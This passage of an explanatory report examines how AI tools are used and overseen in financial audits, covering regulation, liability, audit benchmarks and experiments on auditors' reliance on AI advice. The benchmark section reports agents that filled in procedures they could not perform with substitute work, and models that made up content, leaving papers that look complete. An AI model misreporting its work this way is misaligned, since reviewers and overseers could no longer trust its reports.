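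That holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. The firm also decides how much testing is enough, and it saves money by deciding that little review is needed. The FRC leaves almost every quantity to professional judgment and sets no maximum error rate or minimum share of outputs to review. This lets firms fit their safeguards to very different tools, but inspectors have no numerical standard to enforce.

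### What a reviewer has to do

The FRC expects reviewers to be competent to spot the errors a particular tool makes. Accounting expertise may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. Reviewers should judge whether an output is complete, accurate, consistent with itself and with what they know about the company, and suitable for its purpose. They should also apply professional skepticism and watch for their own automation bias.

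The FRC says only that review "may" include forming an independent view. For a summary, that can mean reading the source. For an AI-written list of risks, the auditor can list possible risks independently and compare the two lists, which is close to the independent search that lowered audit risk most in the earlier calculation. How much review is appropriate depends on the risk that remains after the other safeguards, how far review can reduce it and how much harm an unnoticed error would do.

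The guidance distinguishes reviewing a finished output from overseeing an agent while it works. That oversight happens at control points, like the approval points described earlier. A firm might set a control point before the agent contacts the client or after a certain amount of activity.

The FRC accepts that reviewers may not reliably identify faulty outputs, and gives this as a reason for a firm to control more tightly how its staff use a tool. But the FRC describes a certification that tests the tool's outputs, and sets no comparable test for the reviewers. One such test would be to plant misstatements and check whether reviewers find them, which would satisfy Green's demand for evidence that oversight works.

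### What US auditors must do with flagged items

The US rules bind auditors of listed companies but are less specific about AI. In June 2024 the PCAOB (2024) amended its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk to cover "technology-assisted analysis", its term for analyzing electronic information with technology-based tools. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to the SEC's order in the Federal Register. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first they cover.

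The most practical change is that auditors must evaluate the items their software flags. If it picks out 400 of the wholesaler's invoices for investigation, the auditors must determine whether these point to misstatements or weak controls, either individually or together. A forged invoice that the software doesn't flag will not trigger this duty, so the auditors would have to find it through their general duty to gather sufficient evidence.

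The SEC's order also covers procedures that serve more than one purpose. Auditors might use a single analysis of all the invoices both to assess risk and to test the revenue figure, but the analysis then has to achieve both aims. Finding that December sales look unusual helps the team decide where to look, but it doesn't establish that the sales took place.

Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, notes that the amendments don't specifically address AI or how firms should govern their AI tools. Gadzhieva says firms assume that the existing standards permit AI if they validate it properly, but the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this. US firms therefore have binding duties about the evidence an AI tool produces, but much less detailed official guidance than UK firms on how to build or certify one.

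### The firm's own quality system

A partner who signs one audit can't realistically inspect a platform used in thousands of audits, so the firm must do it. The PCAOB's quality-control standard, QC 1000, will soon govern how US-registered firms organize that work. Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB Quality Control Standard* (2024) quotes the SEC's description of the standard, which requires firms to identify specific risks to their practice and design responses to them. An unreliable AI tool is clearly one of those risks.

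QC 1000 was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year. In September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) eased several requirements, and the SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). A week later, Prickett (2026) confirmed in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* that the effective date remains December 15, 2026.

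The PCAOB's announcement of the easing does not mention AI, but three of the changes could affect how firms manage it. Under one of them, a firm that finds a fault in one audit now has to look for similar faults in others only if the original fault left, or could leave, an opinion without enough evidence or with the wrong conclusion. A serious error in a shared tool should still meet that test, but a firm might dismiss a small error that could matter more for another client.

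Firms may also treat one safeguard as compensating for a weakness in another when they decide whether their quality system is deficient. This is reasonable if the compensating safeguard works. But a firm that tested a tool poorly could cite human review as compensation, and Green objected that institutions use human overseers in this way. The rule's value will depend on whether inspectors ask for evidence that the reviewers find errors.

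Firms may divide certain quality-control roles among several people or give them to outsiders. This could improve decisions, because one person may not have all the skills AI governance requires, but it could also make it harder to establish who approved a bad tool.

### What the signing partner must know

Audits of private US companies follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national accountants' body. In October 2026 it issued a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, which gives advice rather than new requirements. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) reports that one section covers companies' use of AI in their accounts and the other covers auditors' own tools.

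The partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly. Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, said, "Ultimately, the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion" (quoted in Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

A partner can learn that a tool compares invoices with delivery notes, fails on poor scans and needs complete data. But few partners could explain why a language model rated one contract as riskier than another, and the firm may not know either. The duty to understand a tool makes most sense as a duty to know what it can and can't establish, since a partner needs to know this to decide whether the team has enough evidence.

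The team must also document its use of AI. Gadzhieva points out in CalCPA that existing documentation standards apply to AI in full, so a note that the team "used an AI tool" isn't enough. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit should be able to tell from the working papers what the AI did, how the team judged its output and why the team reached its conclusion.

### When a finding becomes advice

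A tool that processes all of a client's records will turn up things the client would like to know. It might show, for example, that the wholesaler pays one supplier 12% more than another for the same goods. In November 2026, the UK regulator warned auditors about sharing such AI-derived insights with clients.

Auditors already have to report significant weaknesses in a client's controls. Telling a wholesaler that nobody compares supplier prices would fit that role. Recommending which supplier to drop would be management advice, and the next year the same firm would audit the results of its own recommendation. AI makes it harder to keep reporting separate from advice because it produces many such findings with little effort, and a client paying for the audit may expect to receive them. A person has to decide which findings are part of the audit, and that person needs to understand independence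 rules as well as the data.

### Compliance decisions about individual people

Compliance tools can lead a bank to refuse someone an account or freeze a payment. Several EU laws regulate human involvement in such decisions, but they cover different decisions and take effect at different times.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties to most listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for those uses until December 2027 at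 the latest.

The date makes little difference to most fraud detection by banks, because Article 14 doesn't cover it. The act's list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. But the list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, so a welfare agency can't assume that calling its tool "fraud detection" exempts it. Software that monitors and evaluates employees' conduct may be covered too. A tool that tests a company's invoices for its auditor isn't on the list.

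Data protection law covers some of the decisions that the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's decision to close someone's account could well qualify. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

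A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" after the software has decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a contract. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that staff almost always follow might count as the decision, even if an employee formally approves it. But Article 22 protects only individuals, so the wholesaler could not use it if a bank closed the company's account.

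The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, addresses banks' decisions most directly. Article 76 allows banks and other covered businesses to make decisions with AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept, refuse or drop a customer, or change how closely they check one. Customers can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity, since an explanation could alert a criminal.

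The requirement depends heavily on the word "meaningful", which the article doesn't define. Review by an employee who can see the evidence, has time to read it and can overrule the software would presumably qualify. The listed decisions also don't expressly include closing an alert or leaving a payment unflagged. The law therefore protects customers from a wrong accusation more clearly than it protects the public from missed money laundering, and a person may never see the payments that the software wrongly clears.

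### Who pays when an AI-assisted audit fails

Suppose the wholesaler's sales director forges £5 million of sales, the audit firm's AI tool passes them and a partner signs a clean opinion. The company later collapses. Four parties might have to answer for the failure, each with different consequences.

The partner mainly risks a fine or a ban from the regulator. In the UK, the lead partner signs the opinion personally on the firm's behalf, but under the Companies Act 2006 the signature alone doesn't add civil liability. In the United States, the opinion carries the firm's name, and the firm identifies the partner in a separate filing. In June 2024, the PCAOB lowered the threshold for holding individual auditors liable for their firm's violations from recklessness to negligence, CFO Brew (2024) reported. The rule applies to people who contribute directly and substantially to a violation. The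 SEC approved the change that August, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. The change could expose a firm's leader to liability for carelessly approving an untested tool, even one who never worked on the wholesaler's audit.

The firm is the most likely to pay damages, because it has the contract with the client and the insurance, but not everyone who lost money can claim. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that auditors generally owe their duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to individual investors who buy shares relying on the accounts. The wholesaler's liquidator could therefore sue the firm, but a bank that relied on the accounts when lending would usually have to show that the firm had accepted responsibility towards it.

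Someone suing an auditor has to show more than a missed fraud. The court would ask whether the team did what a reasonably competent auditor would have done, since a clever forgery can deceive even a careful team. If the team used AI, the dispute would probably depend on whether the firm had tested the tool for this use, and whether the team ignored warnings or relied on the tool for something it couldn't establish. In a US jury trial, the outcome may also depend on how jurors regard auditors who use AI, which researchers have tested in experiments. The standard of competence can also change. If most firms start using software to read every invoice, a firm that samples 60 may have a harder time defending that choice.

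The software supplier is the hardest party to hold liable. Gadzhieva argues in the second part of the CalCPA article that the auditor bears professional responsibility for unverified AI output, that suppliers' contracts "universally" disclaim liability, and that "I relied on the software" has consistently failed as a defense. The first claim fits the standards, but the article cites no contracts or cases to support the other two. Still, an audit firm that accepted a low cap on the supplier's liability might pay out millions and recover only a year's software fees.

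The largest firms also build much of their own software, so they are both user and supplier. They may have little recourse against the company that made the underlying language model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, and doesn't cover purely financial losses from a bad audit.

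The client's directors remain responsible for the accounts. UK directors may approve accounts only if they are satisfied that these give a true and fair view, and knowingly or recklessly misleading an auditor is a crime punishable by prison. The company's own fault can also reduce what the audit firm owes. In *AssetCo v Grant Thornton* (2019), an English judge cut the damages by a quarter because the company had contributed to its own losses. AI changes little about this part of the law, and neither a client that used AI to prepare its accounts nor its auditor could blame the software.

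### Whether the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors.

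A moral crumple zone exists only when someone is blamed for a failure they lacked control over, so rules that hold a person responsible don't create one by themselves. The signing partner has considerable control, including the power to refuse to sign, and receives a share of the firm's profits for taking the risk. Yet in the FRC's contract example, central teams write the prompts, set the score at which the tool selects a contract and keep most of the documentation. If that score is set wrongly, the partner may have no practical way of knowing. Punishing only the partner for this error would create something close to the moral crumple zone Elish describes.

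The rules for firms work against that outcome. ISQM (UK) 1 and QC 1000 make the firm responsible for its quality system, and damages fall mainly on the firm. An investigator therefore has a legal basis for asking who tested the tool and who set the threshold, as well as who signed.

Junior reviewers are more exposed because their initials are on the working papers and the firm can discipline or dismiss them, though they are unlikely to pay damages to the wholesaler's creditors. ISQM (UK) 1 requires firms to give audit teams enough time, but it doesn't specify how many AI-written papers a person can properly review in a day. The hurried junior accountant from the earlier example could therefore still take the blame.

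A bank's compliance analysts are in a similar position. Article 26 of the AI Act would help, because it requires training and authority for the people who oversee high-risk systems, but the exclusion for fraud detection means it doesn't cover many of the relevant tools. Regulators can still pursue people with more control. In 2020 the US Treasury's financial-crime unit fined a former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bank $450,000. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, partly because it had too few investigators to handle them. The penalty fell on an executive who could have changed the cap, rather than on the analysts who never saw the alerts it suppressed.

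## Tests of AI working alone on audit tasks

The earlier calculations about reviewers used invented error rates. Researchers can measure real ones with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with known answers, by counting how many audit tasks a model gets right. Several audit benchmarks cover models that companies have long since replaced, so we can learn little about current AI from their scores. One from September 2026 covers much newer models and comes closest to an auditor's daily work.

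### Whole working papers in September 2026

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on filling in working papers for six invented companies in manufacturing and staffing. Each company's file holds 179 documents on average. Real audit files are confidential, so the researchers wrote a program that generates a company and all its records together. It calculates payroll, for example, by multiplying a plausible revenue for the industry by a plausible share of revenue spent on wages, so that the company's documents agree with one another. Some of the plausible values came from real past audits, with enough random noise added to hide any single client. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours helping to build and correct the material.

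In each of 45 tasks, an agent received the file, the audit plan, the risks and a blank spreadsheet that set out the procedures to perform. It had to find the right evidence, check the client's figures against it and write down conclusions, which is work that firms usually give to junior staff. The researchers scored about ten points in each paper and passed it only if every one was right. Each model attempted every task eight times. The results for six of the eleven were:

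| Model | Papers with every check right | Checks right | Average cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 96% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 95% | $6.49 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 91% | $1.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 91% | $2.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 88% | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 88% | $1.80 |

The first two columns differ so much because small error rates compound. A model with a 96% chance of getting each of ten checks right has only a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of getting all ten right. If a person will correct the paper anyway, the 96% gives a fair idea of how little needs changing, but the reviewer still has to find the faulty 4%.

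Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals still need to review the work. That seems right for these models, although the main results include no pass rate for human auditors on the same papers. Junior accountants make mistakes too, so the scores don't show that a person would have done better. Modus Audit, a company where some of the researchers worked, supported the study. The researchers have published the tasks, so others can check the results.

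Agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes on tasks that the project's auditors estimated would take them 2 to 12 hours. Those estimates exclude time for senior review and corrections, and the agents' writing made review harder than necessary. They explained at length how they had reached an answer, often in sentence fragments, but were less clear about what the evidence showed.

### When the same model tries again

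Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks, and Fable 5.1 did so on 31%. Opus 5.5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks, which an audit firm would want to know. If its chance of passing had been 69% on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on about 5% of tasks (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Instead, it passed 20 of the 45 tasks every time and passed the other 25 on a little under half of its attempts.

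Firms could use repeated testing to identify the kinds of paper that an agent handles reliably, and have people concentrate on the rest. In a live audit, where the correct answers aren't known in advance, a firm could run the agent twice for a few dollars and have a person review any paper on which the two results disagree. This check would still miss mistakes that the agent makes every time.

Auditors who examined the failures found several recurring mistakes. One agent looked for delivery details in a schedule of shipping deadlines and reported that they were unavailable, although the full shipping log was in the file. When checking customers' debts, agents also chose a client-prepared list of receipts over a bank statement, which is stronger evidence. Others added figures to a table without noticing that this changed the column total.

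The agents also tended not to leave anything blank. One procedure called for transactions from after the year end, which can reveal that a customer never paid or that a sale fell through. When the file contained none, agents tested transactions from the current year and wrote up the result instead of recording that they could not perform the procedure. A partner would worry more about a junior accountant who did this than about one who made an arithmetic mistake. The working paper looks complete, and a reviewer who checks only its sums will find nothing wrong.

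Guessing also distorts scores in finance more generally. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a November test by NashNova Research of 230 financial tasks, compared 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. When the researchers accounted for made-up content, the leading combination lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth place. How well the evidence supported the answers depended more on the software than on the model. A firm that builds its own software can therefore reduce guessing even if it has to buy the model.

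One remedy the FRC suggests is to have a second model check the first one's output. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving ten models completed papers and asking them to correct any errors. Before review, 13 of the 45 papers would have passed. Opus 5.5 improved them most, raising the number to 28. The gain was large and cost very little, but 17 papers were still faulty, and some papers scored lower after a model had tried to correct them.

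### Noticing an error and explaining it

Older benchmarks tested smaller parts of the work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, divided the checking of a financial statement into five stages. They tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are out of date, but the scores separate abilities that a single pass rate would combine. *AuditBench* has a matching abstract and appears to be the same work under another title.

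The researchers collected 371 statements from large listed companies and had GPT-4 invent transactions that added up to the figures in them. GPT-4 then planted errors by deleting a row, changing a number, adding a row or moving an item to the wrong category, such as listing a debt among the assets. The model under test received the transactions and the statement. It had to decide whether the statement was right, identify the error, explain how to fix it, cite the relevant accounting standard and produce a corrected table. GPT-4 scored as follows on the parts that the researchers marked as simply right or wrong:

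| Task | One planted error | Several planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 90% | 75% |
| Find the wrong row | 74% | 59% |
| Cite the right standard first | 26% | 19% |
| Succeed at every stage | 4% | 3% |

GPT-4 also accepted every correct statement, so it made no mistakes in judging whether a statement contained an error, but it was poor at locating errors and identifying their causes. Auditors need to do both, because a client can't correct an error in the balance sheet without knowing where it is, and the audit team has to know the cause before it can judge whether other figures are affected.

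The test was easy in one respect, because a few invented transactions added up exactly to each figure, whereas a real company may have millions that don't match so neatly. Some of the poor citation scores may not be due to the tested model, because GPT-4 had generated the reference answers along with the errors, and a separate search program retrieved the standards.

*FINAUDITING* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with real filings. US-listed companies file their accounts in XBRL, a machine-readable format that attaches a standard label to each figure so that software can compare companies. The researchers drew 1,102 questions from 218 filings in which a data-quality committee's automated rules had found errors, and put the questions to 13 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

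The models were much better at classifying a mistake that had already been pointed out than at finding one. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when the question named two labels and asked which of three mistakes linked them. When the models had to search a filing for wrong labels, the best of them, DeepSeek-V3, found at least one in 12% of cases. When they had to extract a reported figure and calculate what it should have been, the best score was 14%.

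The low scores partly reflect how the test was set up. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens (word fragments) and told the models not to explain anything, which left them little room to work through a calculation. The model that scored 14% failed mostly because it didn't put its answers in the required format, and rarely because of its arithmetic. Fixed rules had already caught every error in the test, so a company would hardly need a language model to find them.

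### One changed figure

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can tell accounts with a planted error from clean ones. Panda took the annual figures of 43 large US companies and changed one number at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, completed the main test between March and May 2026, which included 62 sets of accounts with a planted error and 43 clean ones.

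In one item, the income statement gives net income (revenue minus costs) as 101,832, while the cash flow statement gives it as 103,868.64. The two figures must be identical because a cash flow statement starts with the net income from the income statement. It then adjusts that figure to find how much cash the business produced, for example by adding back depreciation, which lowers profit without using cash.

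Here the two figures differ by 2,036.64, exactly 2% of 101,832, so the planted error raised the cash flow figure by 2%. Without knowing anything about the company, anyone who compares the two statements can see that at least one must be wrong. The comparison can't establish which one, so in a real audit somebody would have to check the underlying records.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, caught this error by comparing the two figures. It found all 62 planted errors and raised no false alarms on the clean accounts. But the planted figures often had decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole numbers, and Sonnet 4 sometimes cited the decimals as its reason. When Panda rounded the planted figures and reran the test, it found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms. A fraudster would presumably round too, so 79% is the better estimate.

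### Why flagging everything is expensive

Seven of the fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, flagged all 43 clean accounts, and two more flagged 41. These models rarely missed an error, but their warnings were almost no help in distinguishing accounts with errors from clean ones.

GPT-4.1 raised one false alarm on Cisco's clean accounts. It added up the company's cash, unpaid customer invoices and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and noticed that the accounts gave total current assets as $35.0 billion. It reported the $16.8 billion difference as an error, but the simplified accounts had left out some other current assets, such as expenses that Cisco had paid in advance. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the model's arithmetic was right and the discrepancy was real but harmless.

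The instructions were partly to blame for the false alarms. Panda's checklist asked whether cash, customer invoices and inventory add up to total current assets, which they often don't in honest accounts. Panda has also published instructions that warn models about omitted items, but did not run the full comparison with them. The false-alarm rates therefore apply to one flawed checklist and may not be the best these models could do. Still, Sonnet 4 handled the same checklist, while the newer Opus 4.6 from the same company did not, so a firm that has certified a tool would be wise to test it again whenever the underlying model changes.

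If an auditor needs two hours to clear each false alarm, a model that flags all 43 clean accounts wastes 86 hours. US auditors of listed companies can't ignore the warnings, and after 30 false alarms they may well evaluate the next warning carelessly. In this test, a model that flagged everything was right 59% of the time because Panda had planted errors in more than half of the accounts. Such a model would be right far less often where errors are rare, as in bank payment monitoring.

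Conventional software has the same problem. Panda wrote a program that checked 15 accounting relationships. It raised no false alarms but found only about half of the errors in the full collection. With 30 relationships, it found all the errors but also flagged every clean set of accounts. The hard part is identifying which relationships an honest company can break, and Sonnet 4 apparently did this well enough without a person's help. *AuditCopilot*, a 2025 test on company ledgers, also found that language models were better than rule-based tests and older machine learning at finding irregular entries. The false alarms in Panda's test are therefore not a general reason to prefer the older tools.

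### Fraud cases from the enforcement files

Planted errors make figures inconsistent, which fraudsters usually try to avoid, so *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He et al., 2026) used real cases. It matched the SEC's published enforcement findings on 84 companies to the companies' reports and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several smaller Qwen models.

In one task, models received a company's original profit, its corrected profit and management's explanation of its performance, and had to judge whether the explanation was right. Five of the eight models scored 100%, but the explanation was wrong in all 34 cases, so a program that always answered "wrong" would have scored the same. Auditors also don't have the corrected profit at the time of the audit.

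In another task, models read passages from company reports and decided whether each was misleading. All 294 passages were misleading, according to the enforcement record. GPT-5.5 flagged only 4% of them, and the best model, a version of Qwen, flagged about 25%. Because the set included no honest passages, it is unclear whether Qwen was better at recognizing deception or just more likely to call any passage misleading.

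The low scores look less damning after reading the passages. In one, the newspaper group Tribune reports that revenue rose by 2%, or $131 million, because its publishing, broadcasting and online businesses had improved. The SEC had found that two of Tribune's newspapers inflated their circulation with fictitious sales and free copies counted as paid. Nothing in the passage hints at this, and I doubt an experienced auditor could have guessed it from the same few lines. An auditor would have needed the circulation records, so the test reflects the limits of the evidence more than those of the model.

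Models sometimes gave the right answer for a poor reason. GPT-5.5 called a bank's report misleading because it listed $62 million of total assets alongside $332 million of loans, which is impossible because loans are assets. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and concealed loan losses. If the numbers had been consistent, the model might well have accepted the report.

In the last task, GPT-5.5 read a description of the misconduct and chose which of five types of fraud it was. It was right 52% of the time, compared with 37% for a program that always chose the most common type. Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-5.5 classed Tribune's fictitious newspaper sales as a revenue fraud, but the reference label was distorted narrative, because circulation isn't itself revenue.

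### Checking disclosures and keeping the books

Accounting rules also require companies to disclose specific facts, such as how much of the money owed to them is due in more than a year. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell if a report met such a requirement. They worked with PwC Germany, whose auditors supplied the correct answers for 100 requirements under international standards and 120 under German law. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all now at least three years old.

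GPT-4's best score, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 77% on the international set and 76% on the German one. The researchers were more impressed by the largest version of Llama 2, which identified 96% of the international requirements that reports had failed to meet. But reports had failed to meet 82 of the 100 requirements, so a program that always answered "no" would have identified all 82, with about the same share of false alarms. The researchers were not confident that the models could do this work reliably.

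One of their findings has stayed more relevant than the scores. The auditors had marked 23 of the German items "unclear", meaning that the text lacked the information needed to decide, and none of the models recognized these cases. The 2026 agents that wrote up the wrong year's transactions were far more capable, but they had much the same difficulty reporting that something was missing.

Such mistakes are harder to contain in bookkeeping because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If software credits a customer's January payment to the wrong account, two customers' balances will be wrong in February, and the software may make further bad entries to force the balances to agree with the bank. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, a test by the New York research team Penrose Labs. The team used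 a year's records from a real business to test whether popular models could close its books, meaning check and finalize the accounts for each period.

Public Accountant takes the results as evidence that these models weren't suited to accurate accounting, and suggests that language models handle words better than numbers. That explanation is weaker for current agents, which can write and run programs to do the sums. In addition, GPT-4.1's false alarms came from misreading what correct sums meant. More recently, the software vendor DualEntry reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* that no model scored above 85% on the company's own accounting test. A vendor's test is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the faulty papers that Huang and colleagues found.

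### What the tests leave out

These benchmarks all test AI working alone. An auditor using a model's output might do better or worse than the model by itself, and researchers have tested this in separate experiments.

The benchmarks also give the model its evidence, while auditors spend much of their time trying to obtain it. Huang and colleagues note that auditors request documents from several parties over weeks, and that clients' records can be incomplete and badly organized. In their test, the file contained most of what the agent needed, and it could not ask anyone for the rest. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that auditors ask for more evidence and revise their views as it arrives. KPMG said its agents asked better questions than its auditors did, but none of these benchmarks scores a model's questions.

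A better test could withhold an important document and give credit only if the agent asked for it. An actor or another model could play a finance director who sends the wrong document, promises the right one next week and sounds annoyed at being asked again. Interviews would be harder to simulate, since they are valuable partly for what people let slip while talking about something else.

The tests also largely lack deception, and nobody in them was trying to fool the model. Panda changed only a single figure, chosen at random, and notes that real fraud often involves several coordinated changes that keep the accounts plausible. The wholesaler's forged sales, for instance, would leave net income the same on both statements, so a model with a perfect score on Panda's test would find nothing wrong. The enforcement cases involve real deception, but the companies had designed it years earlier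 to fool investors and human auditors.

Finally, a score usually counts every mistake equally. Suppose one tool makes 42 mistakes in a year (40 false alarms and 2 misses) and another makes 15 (5 false alarms and 10 misses). The second tool is more accurate, but if a false alarm costs £500 in staff time and a missed misstatement costs £200,000 in damages, its mistakes cost about £2 million, while the first tool's cost £420,000. Even misses of the same size can differ in importance, since a £50,000 error matters more if it turns a loss into a profit. A firm therefore has to estimate what each kind of mistake would cost before it can use scores to choose a tool.

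## Experiments on how auditors use AI advice

An AI tool improves an audit only if the auditor follows its advice when it is right and notices when it is wrong. To study this, researchers usually give auditors a written case about an invented client and vary one detail, such as whether a finding comes from AI or from a colleague. They assign the versions at random, so a large difference between the groups' decisions probably comes from that detail. In some of these experiments, auditors gave advice from AI less weight than advice from a person, and in others they questioned it less.

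### When the firm's AI contradicts the client

The best-known experiment, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), tested whether auditors gave evidence less weight when it came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 senior associates at Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because only 4% of them had worked with an AI system on an audit.

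The auditors read about Heartland National Bank, a fictional client that had set money aside for loans it didn't expect to recover. The amount depended on the value of the property securing the loans, and many of the appraisals were out of date. The bank updated them more optimistically than the auditors' own firm did, and ignored the least favorable of three price indices the firm had consulted. By the firm's method, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers were confident in their figures and preferred not to change them. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment.

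The researchers varied two details. The evidence against the bank came either from the firm's valuation specialists or from its AI system, "Amadeus", and was otherwise identical. The bank had updated its property values either by applying market data to every loan in the same way, or by relying on the judgment of its loan officers and analysts. The auditors proposed these average adjustments:

| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
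|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Staff judgment | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors proposed adjustments that were 43% smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI rather than a human. When the bank relied on staff judgment, the source of the evidence made no statistically significant difference. This is worrying because the systematic method left managers just as much room for bias. They could change the value of every loan by swapping one price index for another.

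The auditors understood that their firm had approved the AI. When asked whether the firm regarded the source as credible, they rated the specialists 5.9 out of 7 on average and the AI 5.6, which is not a significant difference. So a firm can't assume that its staff will act on a tool's findings just because they know the firm has endorsed the tool.

The researchers had excluded 29 people who misremembered who supplied the evidence or how the bank made its estimate. When they included all 199 responses, they could no longer show that the effect of the evidence's source depended on the bank's method. In the abstract of the 2022 version, they describe this result in appropriately loose terms, writing that auditors proposed smaller adjustments after AI evidence, "particularly" when the client used relatively objective inputs.

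The case also has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether $20 million or $11 million was closer to the truth. Auditors who weigh identical evidence differently are being inconsistent, but some caution about an unfamiliar system may have been sensible. Auditors at the same firms now use AI routinely, so the gap could be much smaller today or could have reversed.

### What makes auditors more or less willing to listen

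Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025) describes two experiments by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, who had both worked on the Heartland study. Experienced auditors evaluated the value of a patent, and people with business degrees estimated the value of one. Both groups received advice from either a fixed algorithm or one that kept learning from new data. They relied more on the learning algorithm than on the fixed one when the patent's value was highly uncertain, but this preference was much weaker when the value was less uncertain.

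That preference is understandable, since a system that adapts may cope better with an unusual case. But such a system is harder to certify, because the version a firm tested in March may behave differently by June. Ulla notes that how a firm describes a system can significantly change how much people rely on it. A firm could therefore increase its auditors' reliance on a tool without making the tool more accurate.

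Some distrust of AI advice may have more to do with how auditors feel about their own skills than with the AI. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments by Mark Peecher and three colleagues with highly experienced auditors in the Netherlands. The researchers suspected that firms' emphasis on AI skills makes such auditors feel inadequate, and that they dismiss AI-based advice to defend themselves. The participants ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest, according to the Illinois CPA Society (2026).

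The working paper *Coping with changing skill requirements* tested how auditors respond to advice from human specialists who had used AI. Just before the audit case, some participants wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice much more heavily. According to an abstract of the paper, auditors who hadn't done the confidence exercise thought a specialist was less competent the more the specialist relied on AI. Having a person present the AI's conclusions therefore doesn't necessarily make auditors accept them, and may reduce that person's credibility.

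The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. A confidence exercise that made auditors more receptive to bad advice would be harmful. An intervention that made auditors respond differently to good and bad information would be more useful.

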